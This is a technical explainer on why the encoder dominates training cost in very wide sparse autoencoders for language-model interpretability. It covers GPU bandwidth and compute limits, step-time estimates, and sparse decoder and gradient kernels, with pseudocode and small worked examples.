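# Encoder cost and sparse GPU kernels in very wide sparse autoencoders

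## What a wide sparse autoencoder computes, and what limits a GPU

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the activation vector. The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own. The usual explanation, described by He, Wang and colleagues in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is superposition, in which a network represents far more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the same space. An SAE learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers can then find the texts where a direction is active, name it, and add or subtract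 it to change the model's behaviour.

The dictionary may have millions of entries, of which a token uses perhaps a hundred. For each token, training still starts by scoring every entry, and at that size the scoring takes more compute than any other step. How to reduce that compute depends partly on the algebra of the SAE and partly on the hardware.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs from Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the concept that the direction may or may not capture.

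### Scores, selection, sum

Write d for the length of the activation vector, n for the number of latents and k for the number active on one token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work from OpenAI, define the SAE by two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector and b an offset of the same length. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, so each latent owns one row, its encoder direction. Multiplying the matrix by x − b gives n scores, the pre-activations, one for each latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, which leaves z, a vector of length n that is nearly all zeros. The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns, and each latent owns one column, its decoder direction. The second equation adds up the columns of the k surviving latents, weighted by their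 scores, and training adjusts the matrices and the offset to shrink the squared distance between x and x̂. With a batch of B tokens the pre-activations form a table of B times n numbers. (Some versions also add a bias to each score, at almost no cost.)

A case small enough to do by hand has d = 3, n = 6 and k = 2. In this example, b is zero, x = (1, 2, 3), and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding.

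| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |

Only latents 3 and 4 remain nonzero. The decoder returns 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 3), which is a squared distance of 0.16 from x. The encoder needs 18 multiplications, three for each of the six latents. The decoder needs six if the program skips the four latents that are zero, and 18 if it doesn't.

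The widest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the Qwen Team, have d = 2,048, n = 131,072 and k = 100. At these sizes, scoring all the latents for one token takes dn, or about 268 million, multiplications. Summing the 100 chosen decoder columns takes dk, or about 205,000, which is fewer by a factor of n/k, roughly 1,300. The decoder can skip the zeros because the nonzero latents have already been identified. The encoder can't skip latents this way because it needs their scores to identify which ones are nonzero.

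### Three rules for choosing the active latents

TopK dates from 2013. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and tested it on small images of handwritten digits and toys. As described above, their autoencoder computes all the hidden values, keeps the k largest, reconstructs the input from those, and passes the error back through those alone. Every step except the selection is linear. They wanted a faster method than classical sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for every input, and their encoder needs only one matrix multiplication and a sort. TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is.

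BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens. With k = 2, for example, a batch of two tokens keeps four pre-activations, and three of them may come from the same token. The number kept varies from token to token but still averages k, and *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives this as its reason for preferring BatchTopK.

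JumpReLU replaces the ranking with a learned threshold for each latent. Pre-activations above their threshold pass unchanged, and the rest become zero. If every threshold in the small example were 1.5, latents 2, 3 and 4 would all stay. The training loss includes a penalty on the number of active latents, which pushes that number towards the desired level without fixing it directly. Because the number changes in jumps as a threshold shifts, McDougall and colleagues have to train the thresholds with an approximate gradient. They chose JumpReLU because it had shown a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in earlier comparisons.

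For the hardware, the important difference between activation functions is how much data a program needs before it can discard a score. JumpReLU needs only that score and one threshold. TopK must compare the score with the others for the same token, and BatchTopK must compare it with those for the entire batch.

### How wide the dictionaries are

Gao and colleagues supposed that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 must use a very large number of concepts, and that a dictionary must be wide to hold them. Their measurements fit this view. Reconstruction error fell along a regular curve as n grew, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error at the same k, and most of their tests of latent quality improved with width. They eventually trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi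 and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic work that first appeared in 2024, reports dictionaries of up to 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

These widths include dead latents, which are those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million latents were alive. In their own trials, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that makes dead latents reconstruct the remaining error. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which is over twice as wide. The two runs used different language models, and the number of live latents doesn't measure quality. Dead latents still add to the encoder's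 compute, because scoring one takes as much arithmetic as scoring a live one.

Lower error also doesn't prove that a wider dictionary is better. Gao et al. themselves say that comparing errors across different n is unfair, and note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reproduce every vector perfectly without explaining anything. He et al. found that on the outputs of attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens), a dictionary of 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less stably than one of 16,000.

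Titles and abstracts can also mislead about width by adding up the features of many dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports more than 30 million features, spread over more than 400 SAEs. *Llama Scope* mentions millions of features in its title and consists of 256 SAEs with 32,000 or 128,000 features each. The compute needed for a training step depends on the width of the single dictionary being trained, not on the total across dictionaries.

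| Work | First public | Language model | Widest single dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million |
| *Llama Scope* | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 3 | 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 128,000 |
| He and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 65,000 |

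The later suites in the table are much narrower than the two widest SAEs of 2024. Their makers seem to have used the compute to cover more layers and models instead. Qwen-Scope has an SAE for every layer of seven models, and McDougall and colleagues trained their million-latent SAEs at only four layers of each model. Companies may have trained wider SAEs without publishing them, so 34 million latents is a lower bound on the largest width anyone has tried.

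### What a GPU can do in a second

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Scoring one latent for one token takes d multiplications and about as many additions, so the encoder product for a batch takes about 2Bdn operations. Manufacturers quote GPU speed in teraFLOPS, trillions of these operations per second, and the figure depends on the number format. BF16, a common format for training, stores each number in two bytes.

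The arithmetic units can only work on numbers that are already on the chip, and very little fits there. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which sits beside the processor. The L2 cache, the largest on-chip memory that all the arithmetic units share, holds 50 megabytes according to Spheron, a GPU rental company. The encoder matrix of the widest Qwen-Scope dictionary takes 537 megabytes in BF16, more than ten times the cache, so most of it has to be moved from main memory whenever a program uses it. Memory bandwidth is the rate of this transfer in bytes per second. At 16 million latents and the same d, the encoder and decoder together would take about 131 gigabytes and would not fit in one H100's main memory (arithmetic).

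A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A training step launches many kernels one after another, and each usually reads its inputs from main memory and writes its results back, even if the next kernel needs them immediately. A fused kernel combines several operations and keeps the intermediate numbers on the chip.

A kernel's speed also depends on how its data is arranged in memory. The memory system of an NVIDIA GPU delivers data in blocks of at least 32 bytes. When neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers, the hardware merges the requests and the kernel uses every byte delivered. Such reads are called coalesced. Suppose a kernel needs the decoder direction of one latent, which is 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes each. If the decoder is stored latent by latent, these numbers form one run of 4,096 bytes. If it is stored row by row in the d-by-n shape of the equation, each number is 262,144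 bytes from the next, and 30 of every 32 bytes fetched for that latent are wasted.

NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS in BF16 for the SXM version of the H100, with an asterisk, and Spheron's table labels the same number "w/ sparsity". The label refers to a hardware feature that skips zeros when a matrix has two of them in every group of four. This has little to do with the sparsity of an SAE, where zeros outnumber the other entries by a thousand to one and change position with every token. For ordinary, dense products, the peak is half the advertised number. NVIDIA's page for its HGX servers gives that rule for the B200, the H100's successor. The same page lists the dense speed directly for the still newer Rubin and marks all Rubin values as preliminary. The B200's bandwidth is one eighth of the figure in NVIDIA's (2026) datasheet for an eight-GPU machine.

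| GPU | Dense BF16 peak (teraFLOPS) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

The last column is the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. A kernel's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The kernel takes at least as long as its operations divided by the peak speed, and at least as long as its bytes divided by the bandwidth. On an H100, these two minimum times are equal at 295 operations per byte. Kernels above that intensity are compute-limited, while those below it are bandwidth-limited because the arithmetic units wait for data. Real kernels reach neither peak, so the boundary is less sharp in practice.

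For the encoder product the intensity has a tidy form. In BF16 the kernel must read 2Bd bytes of activations and 2nd bytes of weights, and write 2Bn bytes of scores. Dividing 2Bdn operations by the total gives

intensity = 1 / (1/B + 1/d + 1/n)

on the generous assumption that each number crosses between memory and chip only once. The smallest of the three sizes dominates. With a single token the intensity is about 1, because the GPU hauls in the whole encoder to use each weight once. With the Qwen-Scope sizes and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the batch size of McDougall and colleagues, it is about 1,350, far on the compute-limited side. The crossing on an H100 comes at around 350 tokens. Widening the dictionary hardly moves any of this, since 1/n is already negligible.

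Suppose a separate kernel applies the JumpReLU thresholds to the scores of that batch. It makes one comparison per score, whereas computing each score takes 4,096 operations. But reading and writing all 537 million scores moves 2.1 gigabytes of data, which takes about 0.64 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The encoder product takes about 2.2 milliseconds at peak speed, so the separate thresholding step adds more than a quarter to the running time. A kernel that fused thresholding with the product could compare each score before it left the chip.

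Summing the selected decoder columns is also bandwidth-limited. Each two-byte number read is used in one multiplication and one addition, an intensity of about 1 operation per byte. If every column comes from main memory, the sum over 4,096 tokens takes about half a millisecond, compared with 2.2 milliseconds for the dense product, including the zeros. Skipping the zeros therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 1,300 but the time by only a little over four. On Rubin, whose bandwidth has grown faster than its arithmetic throughput, the same estimate gives a speedup of about seven.

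## Estimating where a training step spends its time

The estimates so far cover only scoring the latents and summing the chosen decoder columns. Training also computes a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and an optimizer then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes several more products with the same large matrices.

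### Six products per step

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) lists six main computations in a training step. In the table, X holds the B activation vectors after subtracting b, S holds the batch's pre-activations, and Z holds the latents after selection. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstructions, and H is the gradient with respect to the latents.

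| Product | Formula | Operations, dense | Operations, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | S = X W_encᵀ | 2Bnd | 2Bnd |
| Decoder forward | Z W_decᵀ | 2Bnd | 2Bkd |
| Decoder gradient | Gᵀ Z | 2Bnd | 2Bkd |
| Latent gradient | H = G W_dec | 2Bnd | 2Bkd |
| Encoder gradient | Hᵀ X | 2Bnd | 2Bkd |
| Pre-bias gradient | −H W_enc, summed over tokens | 2Bnd | 2nd |

A training step has six matrix products because the encoder and decoder matrices are each used in three: one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the matrix's own weights, and one that carries the gradient back to its input. The encoder's input is data, which training can't change, so its third product is used only to update the pre-bias b.

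The six products take 12Bnd operations when computed densely. Mudide and colleagues get the same total from the rule of thumb that training a neural network takes six operations per parameter per token. An SAE has about 2 × n × d parameters.

Sparsity shrinks four of the products. Z has k nonzero entries per token, so the decoder forward pass and the decoder gradient can skip the other entries. TopK also blocks the gradient of every latent it discards. H therefore has the same k nonzero positions as Z, and the program computes the latent gradient and the encoder gradient only at those positions. In the example with six latents, only the directions of latents 3 and 4 can change.

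The pre-bias gradient takes little compute for a different reason. Training needs only the gradient's sum over the batch, so Gao and colleagues sum the rows of H first and then multiply the resulting vector by W_enc. This gives the same result in 2·n·d operations instead of 2·B·n·d, whether or not H is sparse.

The sparse column adds up to 2Bnd + 8Bkd + 2nd. Dividing 12Bnd by this total gives

reduction in operations = 6 / (1 + 4k/n + 1/B)

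As k/n and 1/B approach zero, the ratio approaches 6, which is the "up to 6x" that Gao and colleagues give for the limit of extreme sparsity. Most SAEs are very close to this limit. For example, the ratio is 5.98 with the Qwen-Scope sizes and 4,096 tokens. But the summing trick alone removes one of the six products, so sparse kernels can save at most a factor of 5 over a dense program that already uses the trick.

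The order of growth does not show this difference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the encoder and the whole training step the same order, B × d × n in the notation used here, with a larger constant for the step. Sparse kernels reduce that constant from six encoder products to slightly more than one.

### Why the encoder's forward pass stays dense

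The encoder's forward pass must still score every latent, because the scores determine which latents the other matrix products use. Skipping a latent is safe only if its score is proven to be below the k-th largest or, with JumpReLU, below the latent's threshold. Computing an exact score takes only 2d operations, so the proof would have to take fewer. Methods that score fewer latents must either predict which scores will be large or restrict which latents a token may use, and both change the SAE's results to some degree.

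### From operations to seconds

The sparse products spend most of their time moving data, so counting operations greatly understates their share of a training step. The example below uses a wide dictionary with n = 1,048,576 latents, d = 4,096, k = 64, and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments. It assumes an H100 with peak rates of 990 teraFLOPS and 3.35 terabytes per second, and all times are estimated from those rates.

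The encoder's forward pass takes 2Bnd, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, operations. At peak speed that is 1.14 seconds.

The decoder's forward pass has to fetch one direction for each active latent of each token. Reading only the listed rows of a matrix is called a gather. The batch has 8.4 million active latents, and a direction takes 8,192 bytes in BF16, so the gather moves 69 gigabytes in about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take only 0.07 milliseconds. The latent gradient reads the same directions again. The two weight gradients each move about as much data if the program groups the work by latent, so that it gathers the token vectors for one direction, sums them on the chip, and writes the result once. The four products together take about 82 milliseconds, which is 7% of the encoder's time, though they perform only 0.02% as many operations as the encoder.

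The encoder produces 137 billion pre-activations, which take up 275 gigabytes in BF16. Writing them to memory once and reading them back once for selection takes about 164 milliseconds.

The optimizer update is the last part of the step. Gao and colleagues use Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. An Adam update reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. That moves seven numbers per weight, or 28 bytes at the usual optimizer precision of four bytes each. The SAE has 8.6 billion weights, so the update moves 240 gigabytes and takes about 72 milliseconds, regardless of batch size.

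The next table repeats the estimate for a smaller batch and for shorter vectors. Its last row compares the total time with that of a program that computes all six products densely but spends the same time on the scores and the optimizer.

| Part of the step (milliseconds) | Example | B = 4,096 | d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 1,137 | 36 | 213 |
| Four gathered products | 82 | 3 | 15 |
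| Writing and reading the scores | 164 | 5 | 164 |
| Adam | 72 | 72 | 13 |
| Total | 1,455 | 115 | 406 |
| Encoder's share | 78% | 31% | 53% |
| Speedup over six dense products | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Sparse kernels reduce the operation count by a factor of almost exactly 6 in all three cases. They reduce the time by a smaller factor because they don't speed up the score computation or the optimizer, and because the gathers take time.

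These figures rest on several simplifications:

- **Even sharding.** The table of scores alone would fill more than three H100s, so several GPUs must share the work. The times are totals for one GPU's worth of speed, to be divided by the number of GPUs if each has an equal share.
- **No communication.** GPUs that hold different latents must exchange candidates for the top k and add up their partial reconstructions, and the estimate charges nothing for this.
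- **No cache reuse.** The gathers fetch each direction from main memory every time. With 8.4 million fetches from a million directions, a typical direction comes up eight times, and a cache could serve some of those repeats.
- **Peak rates, with no overlap.** Real kernels run below peak. On the other hand, a good encoder kernel can write finished scores while it computes others, which would hide up to half of the 164 milliseconds.

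The estimate also omits writing out the two weight gradients and computing the pre-bias gradient, which together would add only about 13 milliseconds at d = 4,096, again regardless of the batch size.

The estimate leaves out communication, which can take a substantial share of a training step. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports separate computation and communication times for training on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per batch. Its models are transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output, and in this version the latents write to several layers. In the fastest configuration, a step took 0.355 seconds, including 0.074 seconds of communication, or about a fifth of the total. The share may differ for an ordinary SAE because it reconstructs only one layer.

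Assuming that selection takes only as long as reading the scores once is probably too optimistic as well. *Prof-K* (2026) estimates that PyTorch's standard selection routine needs about 40 milliseconds to pick the largest 0.1% of 1.56 billion numbers on an H100, at least twenty times as long as reading them once. On Google's TPUs, approximate selection took longer than the matrix product that produced the scores until *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) made selection the faster of the two.

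### Small batches and the optimizer

With 4,096 tokens per batch, Adam takes twice as long as the encoder product. Batches of about this size are common. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier work tended to use 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Mudide and colleagues train with 8,192, and *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses 2,048.

The two costs are equal when

2Bnd / (operations per second) = 28 × 2nd / (bytes per second)

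Both n and d cancel, which leaves B = 28 × 295, or about 8,300 tokens, on an H100. Below that batch size, the optimizer takes longer than the encoder product, however wide the dictionary is. Rubin has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so the two take equal time at about 5,100 tokens.

The 28 bytes are also a minimum. Stevens says in *Training SAEs* that SAEs balance compute and bandwidth differently from most neural networks, and his code makes two more passes over the decoder at every step. One rescales each decoder direction to length 1. The other removes the part of the gradient parallel to the direction, so that the rescaling doesn't interfere with Adam's averages. Gao and colleagues do both. They also keep a running average of all the weights, and on their GPT-4 runs they clip the gradients, which requires measuring the gradient's overall size. If each of these four operations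 were a separate kernel, together they would add about 67 milliseconds in the example, nearly doubling the optimizer's 72. Clipping would add about 20 more whenever it has to rescale the gradient.

With 4,096 tokens and k = 64, a batch has 262,144 latent activations, so at least three quarters of the dictionary receives no gradient from the main loss. Adam still updates the weights of those latents, because its running averages decay at every step and a weight keeps moving for a while after its last gradient. Updating only the active latents would avoid the memory traffic for the rest, but that would be a different optimizer, and the resulting SAE would need to be tested to confirm that it is as good.

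The simpler remedy is a larger batch, which spreads each update over more tokens. In the example, the time per token falls from 28 microseconds at a batch size of 4,096 tokens to 11 at 131,072. Gao and colleagues chose the larger size mainly for parallelism, because big batches reduce the overhead of dividing the work among GPUs. They found that the final loss hardly depended on batch size when they trained to convergence and tuned the other settings to match. For runs that stop at a fixed compute budget, they say batch size affects the loss substantially, so a larger batch may then yield less progress even though each token takes less time.

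### Short vectors and the scores

Each score takes 2d operations to compute, where d is the length of the activation vector, but always takes two bytes to write and two to read. The time spent moving scores, relative to the time spent on the encoder's arithmetic, is therefore 2 × 295 / d, whatever the batch size or dictionary width. This ratio is 14% at d = 4,096 and 77% for GPT-2 small, the model with d = 768 on which Mudide and colleagues ran most of their tests. Below a d of about 590, moving the scores would take longer than the arithmetic.

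Speedups measured on a small model therefore don't carry over directly to a large one. A method that avoids storing the scores could save up to 40% of the estimated step in the d = 768 column but only 11% in the first column, so a test on GPT-2 small would overstate its benefit for a large model. An encoder product that takes less compute would show a smaller gain on the small model than on the large one.

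### When a sparse product is faster

A sparse kernel doesn't always beat the dense product it replaces. A gathered product moves 2Bkd bytes and takes that many bytes divided by the bandwidth. The dense version takes 2Bnd operations divided by the peak speed. Setting the two times equal gives the break-even density:

k/n = (bytes per second) / (operations per second)

On an H100, the break-even density is 3.35 / 990, or 0.34%. The sparse kernel is faster below that density and the dense kernel is faster above it, even though nearly all of the dense kernel's computation is on zeros. The break-even density is about the same on a B200, at 0.36%, and is 0.55% on Rubin.

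| Latents (n) | Largest k at which sparse wins on an H100 |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 55 |
| 131,072 | 444 |
| 1,048,576 | 3,548 |

For dictionaries of a million latents, any usual k is far below the threshold. At 16,384 latents, a common k of 64 is slightly above it, so dense products may be the better choice. The threshold is approximate, and it rises if a cache holds part of the decoder or if the dense kernel runs well below peak. It drops to 0.17% if the program keeps its weights in four bytes for the gather but converts them to BF16 for the dense product.

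With JumpReLU, the number of active latents isn't fixed and may start high, so it can cross the threshold between dense and sparse decoding during training. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes earlier work on JumpReLU transcoders that monitored this number and switched from dense to sparse decoding once it fell below a crossover point.

### How the estimate compares with OpenAI's account

Gao and colleagues give few timings, but they found that after they installed sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass was "much of the compute" and the pre-activations were "much of the memory". The compute finding is consistent with the example, in which the encoder takes 78% of the time at their batch size.

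The second depends on the batch size. Each weight takes 20 bytes, with four each for the weight itself, its gradient, Adam's two averages and the running average of the weight. The scores take B/(20d) times as much memory as everything stored for the weights. In the example this ratio is 1.6, or 275 gigabytes against 172. With a batch of 4,096 tokens it is 0.05.

They also write that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the very largest scales. That is more than the factor of 6, but the 6 compares only operations in the six products. The other figure compares complete programs, so it includes the effects of the fused kernels, the memory layout and the division of work among GPUs. The auxiliary loss may also account for part of the gap. A program that leaves all its products dense needs three more for this loss (another decoder forward pass, decoder gradient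 and latent gradient), for a total of nine, compared with one in the optimized program. This is a guess at what "naive" means, as the paper gives no breakdown.

Gao and colleagues report that the auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation. They attribute this low overhead to reusing the dead latents' scores from the encoder's forward pass, which avoids a second pass. For each token, the loss uses only the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512, so its own gathered products take 8 × B × 512 × d operations. With a million latents, that is 0.2% of the encoder's operations, about fifty times less than the reported 10%.

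Bandwidth can explain the difference, but the resulting estimate is too high. Gathering 512 latents per token takes eight times as long as gathering 64, or 656 milliseconds in the example, and selecting them requires reading the scores again, which takes another 82 milliseconds. The auxiliary loss would therefore lengthen the step by half. At 16 million latents, the encoder takes sixteen times as long while the gathers take the same time. The step then takes about 22 seconds and the auxiliary loss adds about 2 seconds, or 9%.

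That agreement may be partly luck. Gao and colleagues don't say which width the 10% refers to, and they also describe choosing the number of dead latents as a power of two near d/2. With d = 4,096 this would be 2,048 latents per token, and the estimate at 16 million would rise to 18%. The estimate could also be too high, because all tokens draw on the same dead latents. If only a few thousand remain, their directions fit in the cache and the gathers take much less time than assumed. In a narrow dictionary of 32,768 latents, 512 latents are 1.6% of the total, nearly five times the break-even density, so a dense product would probably be faster for this loss even where a sparse one is faster for the main loss.

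### Smaller runs with published times

Published timings for smaller SAEs suggest that real steps take several times as long as the peak rates imply. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) measured 10.48 milliseconds per step for a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, d = 2,304, k = 128 and a batch of only 64 tokens. At peak rates on an H100, the encoder product would take about 0.1 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the weights, and Adam would take about 2.5 milliseconds. This comparison is rough because the results table doesn't list the GPU or specify whether the time includes the optimizer. A fused kernel shortened the step by 5%, and a much larger gain was unlikely because the sparse products are such a small part of the step.

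*Aligned Training* reports about 13 minutes for a run of 50 million tokens on one H100, or about 32 milliseconds per step at 2,048 tokens per batch. In the largest configuration (65,536 latents, d = 2,304), six dense products, the memory traffic for the scores, and an Adam update would together take about 6.4 milliseconds at peak rates. The 13 minutes is a single figure for all widths and may include running the language model to produce the activations. If it does, much of the remaining time is spent outside the SAE, and a faster encoder or decoder kernel wouldn't reduce it.

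## Replacing the dense decoder and gradient products with sparse kernels

After selection, each token has only k active latents, so two small tables with B rows and k columns can hold the same information as the full table Z. One table lists the indices of the active latents and the other lists their values. With four bytes per index and two per value, both tables together take about 50 megabytes in the million-latent example, where Z would take 275 gigabytes.

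Gao and colleagues compute the four gathered products with two kernels. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only the entries at a given list of positions.

| Product | Kernel | Where the sparsity is | Dense inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder forward | DenseSparseMatmul | Z | Decoder |
| Decoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | Z, transposed | G |
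| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices | The result, H | G and decoder |
| Encoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | H, transposed | X |

The latent gradient requires its own kernel because its inputs, G and the decoder, are both dense and only the result is sparse.

A programmer can easily make the forward pass sparse but leave this product dense by accident, and a test that times only the forward pass would not reveal the mistake. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers train SAEs, has a sparse matrix product called torch.sparse.mm. The torchsparsegradutils library provides a replacement, *sparse mm*, and its documentation lists the dense gradient that torch.sparse.mm computes for the sparse matrix as a known issue. For an SAE, that gradient is a full table of B × n numbers. The replacement computes it only at the nonzero entries, as MatmulAtSparseIndices does.

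### The kernels in pseudocode

The paper describes each kernel in one line, so the pseudocode below is one way to write them. The repository for OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* has the model in model.py and the training code in train.py. D is the decoder with one row per latent, and "latent" and "value" are the two small tables.

```
decode(latent, value, D):                 # DenseSparseMatmul
    for each token t, in parallel:
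        total = d zeros, kept on the chip
        for j = 1 to k:
            total += value[t, j] * D[latent[t, j], :]
        write total + b to reconstruction[t, :]

latent_gradient(latent, G, D):            # MatmulAtSparseIndices
    for each token t, in parallel:
        load G[t, :] once
        for j = 1 to k:
            h[t, j] = dot(G[t, :], D[latent[t, j], :])

weight_gradient(latent, weight, M):       # DenseSparseMatmul, transposed
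    set all n rows of gradient to zero
    sort the (latent, token, weight) triples by latent
    for each latent i in the sorted list, in parallel:
        total = d zeros, kept on the chip
        for each triple (i, t, w):
            total += w * M[t, :]
        write total to gradient[i, :]
```

The last routine runs twice. It returns the decoder gradient when the weights are the latents' values and M is G, and the encoder gradient when the weights are the h from the second routine and M is the input vectors X.

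For the pre-bias gradient, the program sums H over the batch by adding each h[t, j] to its latent's entry in a vector of length n. If the SAE has a bias on each score, this vector is also the gradient of those biases, so their gradient needs no extra computation.

Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after selection. This rarely changes the tables, because the k largest scores are almost always positive. If a slot does hold a zero, its entry in h must also be zero, or the backward pass will train a latent that the forward pass set to zero.

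### A batch of two tokens

We can extend the example with six latents by adding a second token, x = (5, 0, 0). Its scores for latents 1 to 6 are 5, 0, 0, 3, 0 and −4, so TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 1 and 4. For simplicity, we take the loss to be half the squared distance between x̂ and x, so G equals the error x̂ − x.

| Token | Input | Active latents | Values | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
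| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | 3, 4 | 3, 2.2 | (1.32, 1.76, 3) | (0.32, −0.24, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 0, 0) | 1, 4 | 5, 3 | (6.8, 2.4, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) |

In the backward pass, the program first takes the dot product of each token's error with the decoder directions of its active latents. For token 1, both results are 0 because latents 3 and 4 are perpendicular and their scores already give the best reconstruction this pair can produce. For token 2, the results are 1.8 for latent 1 and 3 for latent 4. These two directions overlap, so their sum overshoots the input, and training will lower both scores.

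The active (latent, token) pairs, sorted by latent, are (1, 2), (3, 1), (4, 1), and (4, 2). Latent 4 appears twice, so its gradients are sums over both tokens.

| Latent | Decoder gradient | Encoder gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (9, 12, 0) | 1.8 × (5, 0, 0) = (9, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 3 × (0.32, −0.24, 0) = (0.96, −0.72, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | 2.2 × (0.32, −0.24, 0) + 3 × (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (6.104, 6.672, 0) | 0 × (1, 2, 3) + 3 × (5, 0, 0) = (15, 0, 0) |

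Latents 2, 5 and 6 get no gradient, and the program never reads their directions. Each of the four products takes 12 multiplications, compared with 36 for the dense version.

For the pre-bias b, the summed vector has 1.8 at latent 1, 3 at latent 4 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the encoder gives 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 2.4, 0). The decoder also adds b to every reconstruction, which contributes the sum of the two errors, (2.12, 2.16, 0). Subtracting the encoder product from this sum gives the gradient of b, (−1.48, −0.24, 0).

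### Many tokens, one latent

Decoding is easy to run in parallel because each token has its own row of output. The weight gradients are harder because tokens that share a latent all add to the same gradient row, as both tokens do for latent 4. If two threads read the old value, add to it and write it back at the same time, one addition is lost.

Atomic additions solve this problem in hardware. The GPU reads, adds to and writes back each number in one uninterrupted operation, so a program can add contributions in any order without sorting them first. The million-latent example has 8.4 million contributions of 4,096 numbers each, which require 34 billion atomic additions. With gradients in four-byte numbers, the reads and writes total 275 gigabytes. They would take about 82 milliseconds on an H100 if the cache absorbed none of them, compared with 20 milliseconds for reading the token vectors.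 Latents that are active on many tokens slow the process further, because additions to the same number must happen one at a time.

Sorting by latent lets a kernel add up each row on the chip and write it once. The sort moves only the latent indices and their positions in the tables, so four passes over the list would move about half a gigabyte and take less than a millisecond. One sort serves both weight gradients, because Z and H have the same nonzero positions.

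The latents' lists vary greatly in length, however. A typical latent in the example has eight tokens, while one that is active on 10% of the tokens has 13,000. If each latent has its own thread group, the GPU may finish almost all of them and then wait for a few long sums. It is better to cut the full sorted list into equal pieces of, say, 128 entries and give each piece to a thread group. The group adds contributions until the latent number changes, writes that row and starts the next. Only rows that may continue in a neighbouring piece need atomic additions. Each piece has at most two such rows, so there are at most about 131,000 atomic row additions instead of 8.4 million.

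Atomic additions also make training hard to reproduce. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 because each addition rounds back down, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order of atomic additions depends on which threads finish first, which varies between runs. Summing in four-byte numbers makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them. In an SAE, even a tiny difference can swap the latents ranked k and k + 1 for some token, so that the runs train different directions. Two runs with the same random seed may therefore drift apart even if neither has an error.

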